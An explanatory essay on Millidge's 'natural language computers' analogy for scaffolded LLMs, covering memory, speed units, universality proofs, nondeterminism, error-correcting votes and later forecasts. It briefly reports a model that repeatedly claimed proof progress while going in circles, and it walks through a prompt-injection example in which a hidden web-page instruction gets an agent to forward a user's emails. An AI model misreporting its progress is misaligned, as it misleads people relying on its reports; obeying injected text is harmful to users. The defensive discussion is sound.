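# Beren Millidge's "Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers"

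## What does the essay say?

"Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers" is an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. He posted it on his blog on 11 April 2023 and a day later on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. The essay is about a type of software that had become popular only weeks before, in which ordinary computer code calls a large language model (LLM) many times and combines its answers into a larger piece of work. Millidge argues that such a system is a new kind of general-purpose computer. He calls it a natural language computer because it transforms text, whereas a conventional computer transforms bits.

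Millidge has a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience from the University of Edinburgh. When he wrote the essay, he was head of research at Conjecture, a London company where his team worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The following month he cofounded Apollo Research, and in July 2023 he left to start the AI company Zyphra, where he is chief scientist.

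### The occasion

OpenAI released its model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 30 March the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that takes a goal in plain English and tries to reach it without further instructions. Seth Herd's post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, which appeared shortly before Millidge's essay, describes how such programs work. The code prompts the model to break the goal into subtasks and work on them, using other software where needed. It then prompts the model to choose the next subtask and to check whether the finished ones are good enough. These steps repeat until the model judges the goal met or the user stops the program.

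Millidge relies most on an example from April 2023. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues filled a small simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters and used a language model to produce each one's behaviour. They gave the café owner, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two days of game time, the characters passed the invitation on, one asked another to come as her date, and five turned up at the café at the right hour. A language model could not have done this by itself because it keeps no record of what happened to a character the day before, so the surrounding code kept that record.

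Millidge acknowledges that the idea of wrapping code around a model predates 2023. He thinks long chains of calls became worth building because GPT-4 followed instructions reliably enough. His own main example fits this account poorly, since the Smallville characters ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Park and colleagues explain that programmers' access to GPT-4 was still by invitation only.

### Tokens, context windows and scaffolds

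A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In one call, it receives a text, the prompt, and continues it token by token. The prompt and the continuation must together fit into the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in one call. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, the standard version of the model had a window of 8,192 tokens, and a limited-access version had one of 32,768, or about 50 pages.

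GPT-4 did not learn from its use, so if a later call needed something from an earlier one, a program had to save it and put it back into the prompt. That program is the scaffold, the ordinary code that builds the prompts, chains the calls and connects the model to memory and tools. AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on AI risk, describes scaffolding as any structure that calls an LLM as a subroutine. The word does not usually cover changes to the model itself, such as further training. Nobody seems to know who first used it in this sense, but one early use is in a paper on PromptChainer, a tool for linking prompts together visually.

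Millidge explains in a footnote that he prefers "scaffolded" to Herd's term "agentized" because agents suit one type of task and some natural language programs are not agents. For example, AutoGPT and a script that has a model summarise a long report piece by piece are both scaffolded LLMs. Only AutoGPT is a language agent, meaning that it pursues a goal by planning and acting in a loop, whereas the script follows steps the programmer fixed in advance. In June 2023 a LessWrong post on safety concerns, *Scaffolded LLMs*, adopted Millidge's definition, extended it to systems with several models, and treated language agents as an important subclass.

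### The parts of the computer

Nearly all modern computers descend from a design that John von Neumann described in a 1945 report on a machine called the EDVAC. In this von Neumann architecture a processor works through a list of instructions, and the instructions sit in the same memory as the data they act on. To change what the machine does, one loads different contents into memory and leaves the wiring alone. Millidge sets a diagram of this architecture beside the diagram of the generative agents and claims that builders of scaffolded LLMs have reinvented it. He does not find this surprising, since the von Neumann architecture is a natural way to organise a computer. (Park and colleagues themselves relate their design to an older line of "cognitive architectures", programs that kept short-term and long-term memories and ran in cycles of perceiving, planning and acting. The comparison with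 computer hardware is Millidge's.)

He then matches the parts one by one. The language model corresponds to the processor, or CPU, because it does the system's basic work. A CPU takes in bits and returns bits, while the model takes in strings (sequences of characters) and returns strings, so Millidge also calls the model a natural language processing unit.

The context window corresponds to RAM, a processor's fast working memory. In Smallville, a character's prompt contains a description of the present situation, a selection of memories, and a short file with the character's name, age, traits and way of life. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which still teaches the design in a course chapter, explains that the code inserts this file into every prompt.

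A scaffolded LLM has to store text that does not fit into its context window somewhere else, as a computer stores files on a disk. Many use a vector database, which stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can then search for the passages closest in meaning to a query. The generative agents have a "memory stream", a long list of short entries such as "The refrigerator is empty", each stored with the times it was created and last used.

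Some rule has to choose which entries go into the prompt. Millidge compares such rules to the firmware of a memory controller, the component that handles a processor's requests for data. The rule that Park and colleagues wrote gives every memory a score:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is highest when the program has just used a memory, and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time after that. About 89 per cent remains after a day and about 43 per cent after a week. When the code stores a memory, it prompts the language model to rate the event's importance from 1 to 10; cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory's embedding is to that of the present situation. The code rescales each of the three scores to range from 0 to 1, weights them equally (all the α's are 1), and copies the highest-scoring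 memories into the prompt until the window is full.

The choice of rule affects the output. When Park and colleagues condensed all of Isabella's experiences into one summary and asked what she was passionate about, they got a vague answer about collaboration and a tidy café. When they retrieved her experiences by score instead, the answer mentioned making people feel welcome and planning events such as the party.

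A computer also needs drivers, the software through which a processor controls a printer or a screen. Millidge compares drivers to plugins, which connect a model to tools such as a search engine or a calendar. In Smallville, the game engine does this job by turning the model's sentences, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is checking her emails", into movements on the map.

Millidge regards the scaffold code as the program that runs on a natural language computer. His two examples are a ReAct loop, in which the model alternates between writing out a thought and taking an action, and a program that summarises a book by summarising its parts.

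He also claims that the machine is fully general in theory. He argues briefly that natural language can describe the operations of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation. He adds that such a machine would be useful in practice because many tasks are hard to specify in code but easy to describe in a sentence or two.

### The natural language operation

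Engineers describe a conventional computer by its memory size and operations per second. Millidge wants the same two figures for the natural language computer. He measures its memory by the length of the context window, counting one token as one bit, so GPT-4 has "8 kbit" of RAM. He writes that this puts the technology at the level of the Commodore 64, a home computer of the early 1980s. The comparison is generous on his own terms, since a Commodore 64 had 64 kilobytes of memory, 64 times as much as 8 kilobits.

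To describe speed, Millidge invents a unit called the natural language operation, or NLOP. One NLOP is one call to the model to attempt one task, which he assumes takes about 100 generated tokens. He puts GPT-4 at about 1 NLOP per second and GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 10. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and he reports no measurements to support them. An ordinary processor performs billions of arithmetic operations per second, but Millidge considers a direct comparison unfair because one NLOP accomplishes much more than one processor instruction. He still thinks the rate matters, because in his experience GPT-4's slow responses held back people building on it more than its price did.

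### Assembly language and dataflow

Programmers usually write in languages that bundle many of a processor's elementary instructions into one. Millidge thinks natural language computing in early 2023 had got about as far as the lowest of these, assembly language, which has commands such as "mov", which copies a value from one place to another. Its equivalents of "mov" and "goto" are a handful of standard techniques, including chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and self-correction loops, in which it checks and revises its own output. He regards libraries such as LangChain, which supply prompt templates and ways of connecting model calls, as the first primitive compilers. Nothing yet corresponded to C, the language used for much of the world's system software.

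The generative agents provide a detailed example of another of these techniques, reflection. The code adds up the importance ratings of a character's latest experiences. When the total passes 150, which happened two or three times per game day, the code sends the model the 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient questions that could be answered from them. It searches the memory stream with each question, then has the model draw general insights from the memories it found, citing by number the ones that support each insight. The code saves the insights as new memories, so later reflections can build on them.

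Park and colleagues illustrate the effect of reflection with a student named Klaus, who was asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with. Without reflection, he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but barely knew. With reflection, his memory stream held the insights that he cared about research and that Maria did too, and he chose Maria.

The techniques are larger than the assembly commands they are compared to. One line of assembly language generally stands for one processor instruction, whereas a reflection takes several calls to the model with searches in between. Millidge himself says the techniques sit at a higher level than a single NLOP, so "subroutines" might have been a closer comparison.

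Millidge sees another difference in the order of execution. In the classical picture, a processor carries out its instructions one after another. A scaffold can send any number of calls to the model at the same time, provided that none depends on another's output. Such a program is naturally drawn as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which each call is a point and an arrow runs from it to every call that uses its output. The arrows never lead back to where they started. A call can begin once every call that points to it has finished. The graph may also grow as the program runs, since the answer to one call can lead to new ones. Computer designers had long known of machines that work this way, called dataflow architectures, and Millidge concludes that scaffolded LLMs are a reinvention of those as well.

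How much a program gains from this depends on its structure. A book summariser gains a great deal, but AutoGPT gains little because each turn of its loop depends on the result of the previous one.

### A worked example: summarising a book

Suppose a book is 100,000 tokens long and the model is GPT-4, which has a window of 8,192 tokens. The book does not fit, so the scaffold cuts it into 17 chunks of up to 6,000 tokens, which leaves room in each call for the instruction and the answer. The model summarizes each chunk in 300 tokens. The 17 summaries total 5,100 tokens and fit in one window, so a last call can merge them into a single 300-token summary.

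| Step | Calls | Tokens generated | NLOPs at 100 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the chunks | 17 | 5,100 | 51 |
| Merge the summaries | 1 | 300 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 5,400 | 54 |

At Millidge's rate of 1 NLOP per second, the job takes about 54 seconds if the calls run one after another. Because no chunk depends on any other, all 17 calls can run at the same time and finish in 3 seconds. The merger takes another 3, for a total of about 6. In general, when calls run in parallel, the time depends only on the longest chain of calls that have to wait for each other, rather than on the total number of NLOPs.

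This is clearer with a book ten times as long, which yields 167 chunks. Their summaries are too long for one window, so the program summarises them in 9 groups before the final merge. The whole job takes 177 calls and 531 NLOPs, or nearly nine minutes in series. In parallel it takes 9 seconds, only 3 more than the short book.

Millidge writes that the structure of the program, not the "hardware", limits this kind of parallelism. But in April 2023, OpenAI also limited ordinary customers to a default quota of 40,000 GPT-4 tokens per minute, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. Processing the 100,000-token book uses about 110,000 tokens, so it would have taken more than two minutes instead of 6 seconds.

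Millidge defines an NLOP in two ways, first as one call that performs one task and then as roughly 100 generated tokens. He later returns to the first definition, counting a request to summarise a list of documents as a single NLOP. The book in the example takes 18 NLOPs by the first definition and 54 by the second, and the two counts agree only when answers are about 100 tokens long. Under the first definition, a figure such as "1 NLOP per second" has no fixed meaning, because longer answers take longer to generate. The second makes the speed well defined, but an NLOP is then no longer a task, since 100 tokens is only about a third of a summary in the example.

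Neither count measures how much the model has to read. At OpenAI's prices at the time, 3 cents per thousand tokens of prompt and 6 cents per thousand generated, the job costs about $3.50, and about nine-tenths of that is for input. Millidge calls the concept of an NLOP "almost completely underspecified". He points out that there is no theory of what a single NLOP can and cannot do, and no known minimal set of operations from which one could build all the others, as engineers can build any digital circuit from a single type of logic gate.

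### Models as "cognitive hardware"

Millidge argues that although every part of a scaffolded LLM is software, the model behaves so much like hardware that the likeness is "stronger than an analogy", and he calls models cognitive hardware. A programmer can correct a mistake in the scaffold in minutes, but retraining a large model to correct a mistake may take months and a great deal of money. Further training after the main run can adjust a model's behaviour somewhat, but he thinks much of it is settled by then, and customers have to take the model as it is, as they do with a chip. He compares companies such as OpenAI to chip-makers such as Intel, and bases several of his forecasts about the industry on this comparison.

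Models are also general-purpose, like processors. The same model can summarise a book or run a simulated town, depending on the scaffold. In principle, a developer can replace one model with another by changing a single line of code, but Millidge notes that this rarely goes smoothly because developers fill their scaffolds with prompts and safeguards that suit one model's quirks. He compares this to the early decades of computing, when programmers wrote for one machine and had to start again for the next.

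One section of the essay covers where the comparison breaks down, mainly the unreliability of individual NLOPs. The essay makes no argument about alignment, although alignment was Millidge's job at the time. It comes closest in the discussion of cognitive hardware, where he remarks in passing that models are hard to take apart, debug or repair without powerful tools for control or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). He presents this as another similarity between models and chips. He touched on what the design might mean for safety only later, in a short reply to a reader on LessWrong.

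## How far does the comparison with a computer hold?

### Generality

Millidge bases his claim that the machine is "fully general" on the fact that natural language can describe the operations of a Turing machine. That shows that someone could write the instructions down, but not whether a language model would carry them out correctly at every step. Dale Schuurmans of Google Brain had answered this question for one model three months before the essay appeared.

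Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, noted that a model is equivalent to a finite automaton if it reads a bounded number of tokens and always gives the same output for the same input. A finite automaton has a fixed number of possible states, so it cannot do some simple jobs, such as checking whether brackets match when the text can be arbitrarily long. Schuurmans removed this limit by giving the model an external memory. He based the design on von Neumann's, with the language model as the CPU, and so made the essay's central comparison before Millidge did.

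The memory is a dictionary, a list of names with a value for each. A short loop of Python code takes the prompt stored under the name "op", fills in any values the prompt refers to, and sends it to the model. The code then searches the answer for assignments and writes them into the dictionary. One of these assignments puts a new prompt under "op", and the loop starts again. The loop stops when it finds the word "halt" under "op". Schuurmans limited the code to simple pattern matching so that the result would not follow from the code's own computing power.

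Schuurmans used this loop to run a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine. The machine works on an endless tape of 0s and 1s and is always in one of 15 states. At each step, it looks up its current state and the current symbol in a table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Schuurmans wrote one prompt per state. The prompt for state A amounts to "write 0, move right and go to B, but if the current symbol is 1, write 1, move right and stay in A". The model only has to pick the half of the rule that matches the current symbol.

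Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state acts the same way on both symbols, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans ran all 29 through Google's Flan-U-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and got the right answer every time. That completes the proof, because a run of any length only repeats those 29 prompts. Some other models failed, and he never got reliable answers to rules of the form "if, then, else", so he rewrote them all as "if, then".

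Universality is a weak property, though, because even a simple controller with unlimited memory is universal. In this design, a lookup table with 29 entries could replace the 540-billion-parameter model, and the machine would compute the same things faster. The proof therefore reveals very little about language models in particular, and nothing about how well they summarise or plan.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, concede that the pattern-matching code weakened the earlier result because it did part of the computing, and their new design removes it. The model reads the symbols at the front of a long string and adds its output to the end, and its window then moves one place along. They proved that 2,027 rules for what to add are enough to imitate the same universal machine. With a single system prompt (standing instructions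 that come before the user's text), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. But something outside the model still has to store a string of unlimited length and move the window along it.

Stephen Fowler gave a shorter argument in a footnote to his June 2023 LessWrong post on safety concerns, which used Millidge's definition. NOR gates, which output 1 only when both inputs are 0, are enough on their own to build any digital circuit. A model can easily act as a NOR gate, so a scaffold could in principle build any circuit from model calls. Fowler called this "ridiculously inefficient".

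Millidge was asking for a small set of basic operations on text, perhaps including "summarise" and "compare", from which one could build every other language task. Neither Fowler's NOR gate nor the universality proofs bring us closer to such a set. A circuit of NOR gates works on bits, and to summarise a page it would have to reproduce the arithmetic of something like a language model. A model the size of Flan-U-PaLM does about a trillion multiplications and additions per token, and each of those takes at least a hundred gates. If each gate is one call to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the calls run one after another at Millidge's rate of 10 per second, a single token would take more than 300,000 years.

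### Memory

A commenter on LessWrong questioned Millidge's choice to count a token as one bit. A model's vocabulary has roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, so it takes 13 to 17 bits to pick one out. Another reader objected that human text is so predictable that a token carries only about 2.5 bits of information. Millidge replied that a scaffolded LLM works on meanings, so its memory should be measured in its own basic units. He agreed that tokens were probably the wrong unit and suspected that someone would have to work out an idealised "semantic bit".

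The choice decides whether the Commodore 64 comparison works:

| Bits per token | 8,192-token window | 32,768-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Millidge) | 1 kilobyte | 4 kilobytes |
| 2.5 (information in ordinary text) | 2.5 kilobytes | 10 kilobytes |
| 16 (size of the vocabulary) | 16 kilobytes | 64 kilobytes |

Only the larger window, at 16 bits per token, matches the Commodore's 64 kilobytes.

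The commenter also thought that the context window was more like a processor's registers than its RAM. Registers are the few storage cells that a processor works on directly, and data in RAM must be loaded into them first. A modern processor has about 32 registers of 32 bits each, or 1 kilobit in total, while GPT-4's window held about 80 kilobits at 10 bits per token. The commenter concluded that a model can do useful work with its context window alone, whereas a processor with only its registers is little more than a calculator. The commenter thought this might explain why developers took so long after GPT-3 to build elaborate scaffolds. Millidge preferred a simpler explanation, that GPT-3 was too unreliable and that developers had had little more than a year with it before ChatGPT came out.

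Millidge accepted that the context window might be closer to registers than to RAM. His main point was that scaffolded LLMs had only two levels of memory, while computers had developed many. The register comparison seems better, since a model can act only on text that the scaffold has already loaded into the window. It also agrees with Schuurmans, who treated the external dictionary as RAM.

Neither comparison captures how the quality of a model's work depends on how much it reads. A processor reads a full memory as accurately as an empty one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, base their method on the observation that a model's output gets less reliable as its context grows, so they give each call as little text as possible.

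### Instructions and data

A von Neumann machine keeps instructions and data in the same memory, so only convention separates them. Millidge points out that the same is true of prompts. A prompt to summarise some documents contains both the command and the documents, and the model receives them as one run of text. He saw conventions forming, such as GPT-4's system prompt, which he took as a hint of "protected memory regions".

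This makes an attack called prompt injection possible. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and somebody has hidden an instruction on the page to forward the user's latest emails to a certain address. The model receives that instruction in the same form as the user's request. If the scaffold also gives the model an email tool, the model may forward the emails.

Conventional computers have had the same problem. Attackers learned to put machine instructions into a field meant for data and get the processor to run them. Chip designers responded with processors that can block the execution of anything in memory marked as data. Millidge's phrase overstates what the mechanism does, because a system prompt has no comparable protection. Its tokens go through the same network as all the others, and any priority the model gives them comes from its training.

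Much recent work on the problem tries to make the model itself distinguish instructions from data. Developers train it to rank instructions by their source, or mark outside text with special tokens or a different internal encoding. This stops many simple attacks, but attackers who study a particular defence can often still get past it. Other designs separate instructions from data in the scaffold. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, a second model without access to any tools reads the outside text, and ordinary code controls where the resulting data may go. This can rule out whole classes of attack, because the code enforces the rule whatever the model does. But such a system is less flexible and struggles with a request like "do what the to-do list in this email says", where the plan has to come from the outside text.

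### Reliability

Millidge lists three ways in which an NLOP is worse than a processor instruction, using summarising as his example. Summarising is unreliable, since different models and prompts produce summaries of very different quality. It is underspecified, because a text has many valid summaries and nobody can say which is best. It is also non-deterministic, meaning that the same prompt can produce different outputs. He says this happens even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the most probable next token, because CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, uses speed optimisations that are non-deterministic.

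The observation is correct, but the explanation needs revising. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies the cause. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, 10²⁰ + 0.1 − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1 comes out as 0.1. The usual explanation is that a GPU does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

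The company's researchers tested this by multiplying the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and got the same result every time. They explain that the routines which run a language model almost never depend on which calculation finishes first. The output varies because a server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many requests other customers are sending. To stay fast, the routines divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model chooses, and therefore the rest of the text. In one of the company's tests, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens.

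Millidge was therefore right to blame optimisations for speed, but each of them is deterministic, and the randomness comes from changes in the server's traffic. Processors other than GPUs show the same effect. It also affects an assumption of the universality proofs, that a prompt always gets the same answer at temperature zero. An ordinary server does not guarantee this, although the rounding changes the answer only when two tokens are nearly equally likely.

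This makes non-determinism the most fixable of the three differences. The company rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affects the order of the sums. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproducibility is now an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit, though it makes the service slower. One later system, LLM-42, reduces the slowdown by enforcing determinism only for the requests that need it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) warns that fixing the seed of the random number generator removes the randomness of sampling but not the differences that come from the server.

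Many researchers do not report which software ran their model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a survey by Pape and colleagues of 9,018 papers whose authors ran language models locally. Among the papers that came without code, only about 36 per cent named the program that ran the model. Such details can change the output. When Verma switched only the routine that computes attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to each other, the text changed for 39 to 55 per cent of prompts. The changed text is not always worse, but accuracy can change too. Pape and colleagues found that one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five programs for running it. In Millidge's terms, the same chip gave different results on different motherboards, though some of the gap came from default settings that users could correct.

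Determinism does not make a model right, of course. A deterministic model that makes a mistake will make the same one every time.

### Correcting errors

Small error rates matter because scaffolds chain calls together. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the probability that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Millidge expected builders to need "semantic" error-correcting codes, analogous to those that repair flipped bits in hardware. The simplest such code is repetition. If the scaffold runs every step three times and takes the majority answer, a step fails only when at least two runs are wrong, which happens about 0.03 per cent of the time. The probability that all 100 steps succeed rises to about 97 per cent, but the scaffold makes three times as many calls.

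This works only if the runs fail independently. If all three always make the same mistake, the probability stays at 37 per cent and the extra calls don't help. Fowler saw this problem in 2023 but took some hope from quantum computing, where theorems show that error correction can keep a large circuit accurate as long as each component's error rate stays below a threshold. Such theorems usually assume that errors are random, however, and he expected language models to make highly correlated ones. He thought the problem would be even worse if a language model also corrected the errors. He was unsure how serious the obstacle would be, and called the answer "incredibly important".

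Meyerson and colleagues ran the best test so far. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and made a separate call for every move. Each call received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the position of the disks and the previous move. It had to return the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next call.

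The scaffold repeated each step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, on the theory that a long answer to a simple step is a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Roughly one answer in 1,000 was wrong among those of up to about 700 tokens, compared with about one in ten among longer answers. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

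The mathematics explains why so small a lead is enough. Suppose a call gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one wrong answer it might give instead. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the probability that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999, a lead of three votes leaves about a one-in-a-billion chance of a wrong result at any one step, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9 per cent of the time. With a lead of two, it succeeds about 35 per cent of the time, and without voting, effectively never. Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about a thousand times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The method would fail if each call covered several moves, because long answers rarely match exactly, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

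Errors were mostly independent. In two trial runs on 10,000 sample steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than would be expected if errors were independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than the rest. Discarding suspicious answers removed some of these shared errors. The problem Fowler worried about did occur, but it was manageable in this task, where nearly all the steps are alike.

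The task also suited the method because the prompt supplied the strategy, leaving the model only to follow it, and because every step had one correct answer, which let the scaffold compare votes character by character. Two good summaries of the same chapter will almost never match, so this kind of voting cannot correct errors in summarization, Millidge's main example of an operation. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model could make mistakes too, which is Fowler's problem again. In an early extension, they have models vote on different ways to split up a problem. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, where the final answer is again easy to check.

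Millidge described what can happen without such a check in a 2026 comment on LessWrong, where he posts as beren. He had spent the weekend after the release of "sol" (apparently OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) having it work on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem in number theory. Whenever it stopped, he told it to keep going. It kept returning with a promising new formulation of the problem and a claim to have proved something along the way. After a day of this he grew suspicious, and eventually concluded the model had been going round in circles almost the whole time. He found it very good at making its progress sound convincing, and thought someone without a deep background in the subject would struggle to see through this.

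This is one person's experience with a model that OpenAI has since surpassed, and Millidge says in the same comment that AI systems do make new mathematical progress. He attributes the failure to weak "metacognition" and thinks an expert's guidance helps much more than encouragement. He also wonders how many failed attempts lie behind each conjecture that a lab announces it has solved. In his weekend experiment, the model that produced each step was also the only check on it. A proof checker such as Lean is a better check because it can test a formal proof mechanically, without comparing votes, but no such program exists for summaries.

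## Which of its expectations came true?

Millidge gave figures and dates only for the forecasts about the cost of training. Most of the others were only about direction, such as more levels of memory or easier switching between models, which makes them easier to get right.

### Scale

Context windows had grown fourfold in three years, from GPT-3's 2,048 tokens to GPT-4's 8,192. Millidge predicted that exponential improvement would continue for at least a few more years. At the old rate, the window would have reached about 45,000 tokens by December 2026, but Anthropic offered 100,000 in May 2023, within weeks of the prediction. In *Virtual Machinations*, the programming-language designer Erik Meijer gives 128,000 to 200,000 tokens for the largest widely used models of early 2024. Google announced a million-token window that February, and a million was still a common maximum for leading models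 in early 2026.

Millidge was right that context windows would grow, but he far underestimated by how much. Most of the growth came in the first ten months, rather than through the steady doubling of Moore's law. By his count of one bit per token, a million tokens is about 122 kilobytes, roughly twice the memory of a Commodore 64. Meijer warns that the window is not really random-access memory, because models seem to pay more attention to the beginning and end of their input.

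Millidge's speed estimates were too high from the start. He put GPT-4 at 1 NLOP per second, which is 100 tokens per second at 100 tokens per NLOP. Developers who timed GPT-4 in 2023 usually got 5 to 20 tokens per second, or 0.05 to 0.2 NLOPs per second. At 10 tokens per second, summarising the 100,000-token book from the worked example would have taken nine minutes in series instead of 54 seconds, and a minute in parallel instead of 6 seconds.

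By early 2026, leading models commonly generated about 50 to 150 tokens per second, so they had only just reached the speed Millidge had credited to GPT-4. Some smaller models were much faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that runs on unusually large chips from Cerebras, generates more than 1,000 tokens per second, or 10 NLOPs. The large models did become roughly ten times faster, but users do not always notice because many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

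Millidge put the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million and reported an expectation that the largest runs would cost $1 billion within two years, by April 2025. Costs probably hadn't reached that level by then. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, one of the largest models of its time, which came out in July 2025. Labs seldom publish training costs, but by late 2026 a billion-dollar run would have been a small part of their budgets. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, including the cost of serving customers as well as training.

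He also expected spending on a single run to hit a ceiling of around $10 billion within five to ten years, because he thought almost no company could afford that much. That period doesn't start until 2028, and there is no public evidence of a $10 billion run so far. But his reason already looks wrong, since Anthropic alone holds more than $100 billion in cash and short-term investments.

### Languages and compilers

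The best candidate for a real compiler is DSPy, which Khattab and colleagues at Stanford published six months after the essay. Programmers using DSPy declare the inputs and outputs of each step instead of writing prompts. For the book summariser, they would declare a step as "chapter -> summary", choose a technique such as chain of thought, and supply some example chapters and a way to score the results. The compiler runs the program on the examples, keeps the runs that score well, and pastes them into the prompt as demonstrations. Khattab and colleagues reported that such programs generally beat ordinary prompts with a few examples by more than 25 per cent on GPT-3.5 and more than 65 per cent on a small Llama 2 model.

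Meijer went further and designed a language. He too describes a new kind of computer, a "neural computer", but he assigns the parts differently. The tools are the instruction set, and the model corresponds to the branch predictor, the part of a processor that predicts which instruction will come next. The code around the model stops it as soon as it has written a tool call, runs the tool, and inserts the real result in place of whatever the model would have generated. Meijer notes that the model differs greatly from a branch predictor because it generates the program as it goes, rather than predicting the path through an existing one.

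Meijer found that models sometimes alter the results their tools return. If a weather service returns 10,000°F for Palo Alto, the model may silently change it to 100°F. His remedy is modeled on a processor's registers. The code stores each result under a name, such as @weatherPaloAlto, and the model handles only the name. A program in his language is a set of logical rules embedded in English explanations. For example, one rule finds the weather in a city by looking up the city's coordinates, using them to find the address of a forecast, and fetching the forecast. Users can save a sequence of steps that the model has produced and give it to the model as a new tool.

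Neither DSPy nor Meijer's language has become what C was for conventional computers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, suggested in a June 2025 talk that the new language is English. He called ordinary code Software 1.0, neural network weights Software 2.0, and prompts Software 3.0. He compared the model and its context window to the same computer parts as Millidge did, but likened the technology to computing in the 1960s rather than the early 1980s, because computers in the 1960s were so expensive that many people shared one remotely.

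Practice has mostly followed Karpathy's description. Developers give agents their standing instructions in plain text files and have models write much of the scaffold's conventional code. Millidge was right that better compilers would come, but the layers of abstract languages he hoped for have hardly appeared. These languages became less necessary because models got better at understanding loose instructions.

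### More levels of memory

Millidge expected scaffolded LLMs to go beyond their two levels of memory, and this is one of his clearest successes.

In October 2023, Packer and colleagues at Berkeley published MemGPT, which they modelled on an operating system. Its prompt includes a small notepad that the model can edit and a queue of recent messages. It keeps a full log of old messages and a searchable archive outside the context window. When the queue is nearly full, the code inserts a warning so that the model can save information before the code replaces the oldest messages with a summary. In their tests with questions about earlier conversations, GPT-4 answered 32.1 per cent correctly when it had only a summary of those conversations, and 92.5 per cent with MemGPT.

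Millidge had also guessed that a scaffold might split one operation into several calls, each reading a different part of the stored text. In 2025, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab built almost exactly this and called it a recursive language model. The scaffold stores a long document as a variable in a Python program and shows the model only the question. The model writes code to search the document and cut it up, and calls itself or another model on the pieces. On a difficult test of reading long texts, GPT-5 mini with this scaffold got more than twice as many answers right as the larger GPT-5 did when it read everything at once.

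Millidge also expected new levels inside the model, and those exist. In DeepSeek's V3.2, a component that takes little compute scores all the earlier tokens, and the attention step, which takes more, then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens.

### Which model does which step

In a footnote, Millidge predicts that programs will send each operation to the smallest and cheapest model that can do it reliably. Anthropic described such a system in June 2025, a research tool in which Claude Opus 4 planned a search and several copies of the smaller, cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 carried out parts of it in parallel. On the company's internal test, it did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. Two months later OpenAI gave ChatGPT a router that sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons first. The forecast was right, although such systems are not always cheap,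 since Anthropic's used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

Millidge also foresaw a debate over whether to use long chains of simple prompts or a few complex ones, like the debate among chip designers over whether processors should have simple instructions (RISC) or complex ones (CISC). He thought language models leaned towards the complex side.

The argument took place, as expected. In the same week as Anthropic's post, Cognition published *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, arguing that agents working in parallel make conflicting decisions because none sees everything the others have done. Meyerson and colleagues' million-step run is the extreme case on the simple side. But most coding agents work from one long prompt and a growing record of what they have done, so the complex side is ahead, as Millidge predicted.

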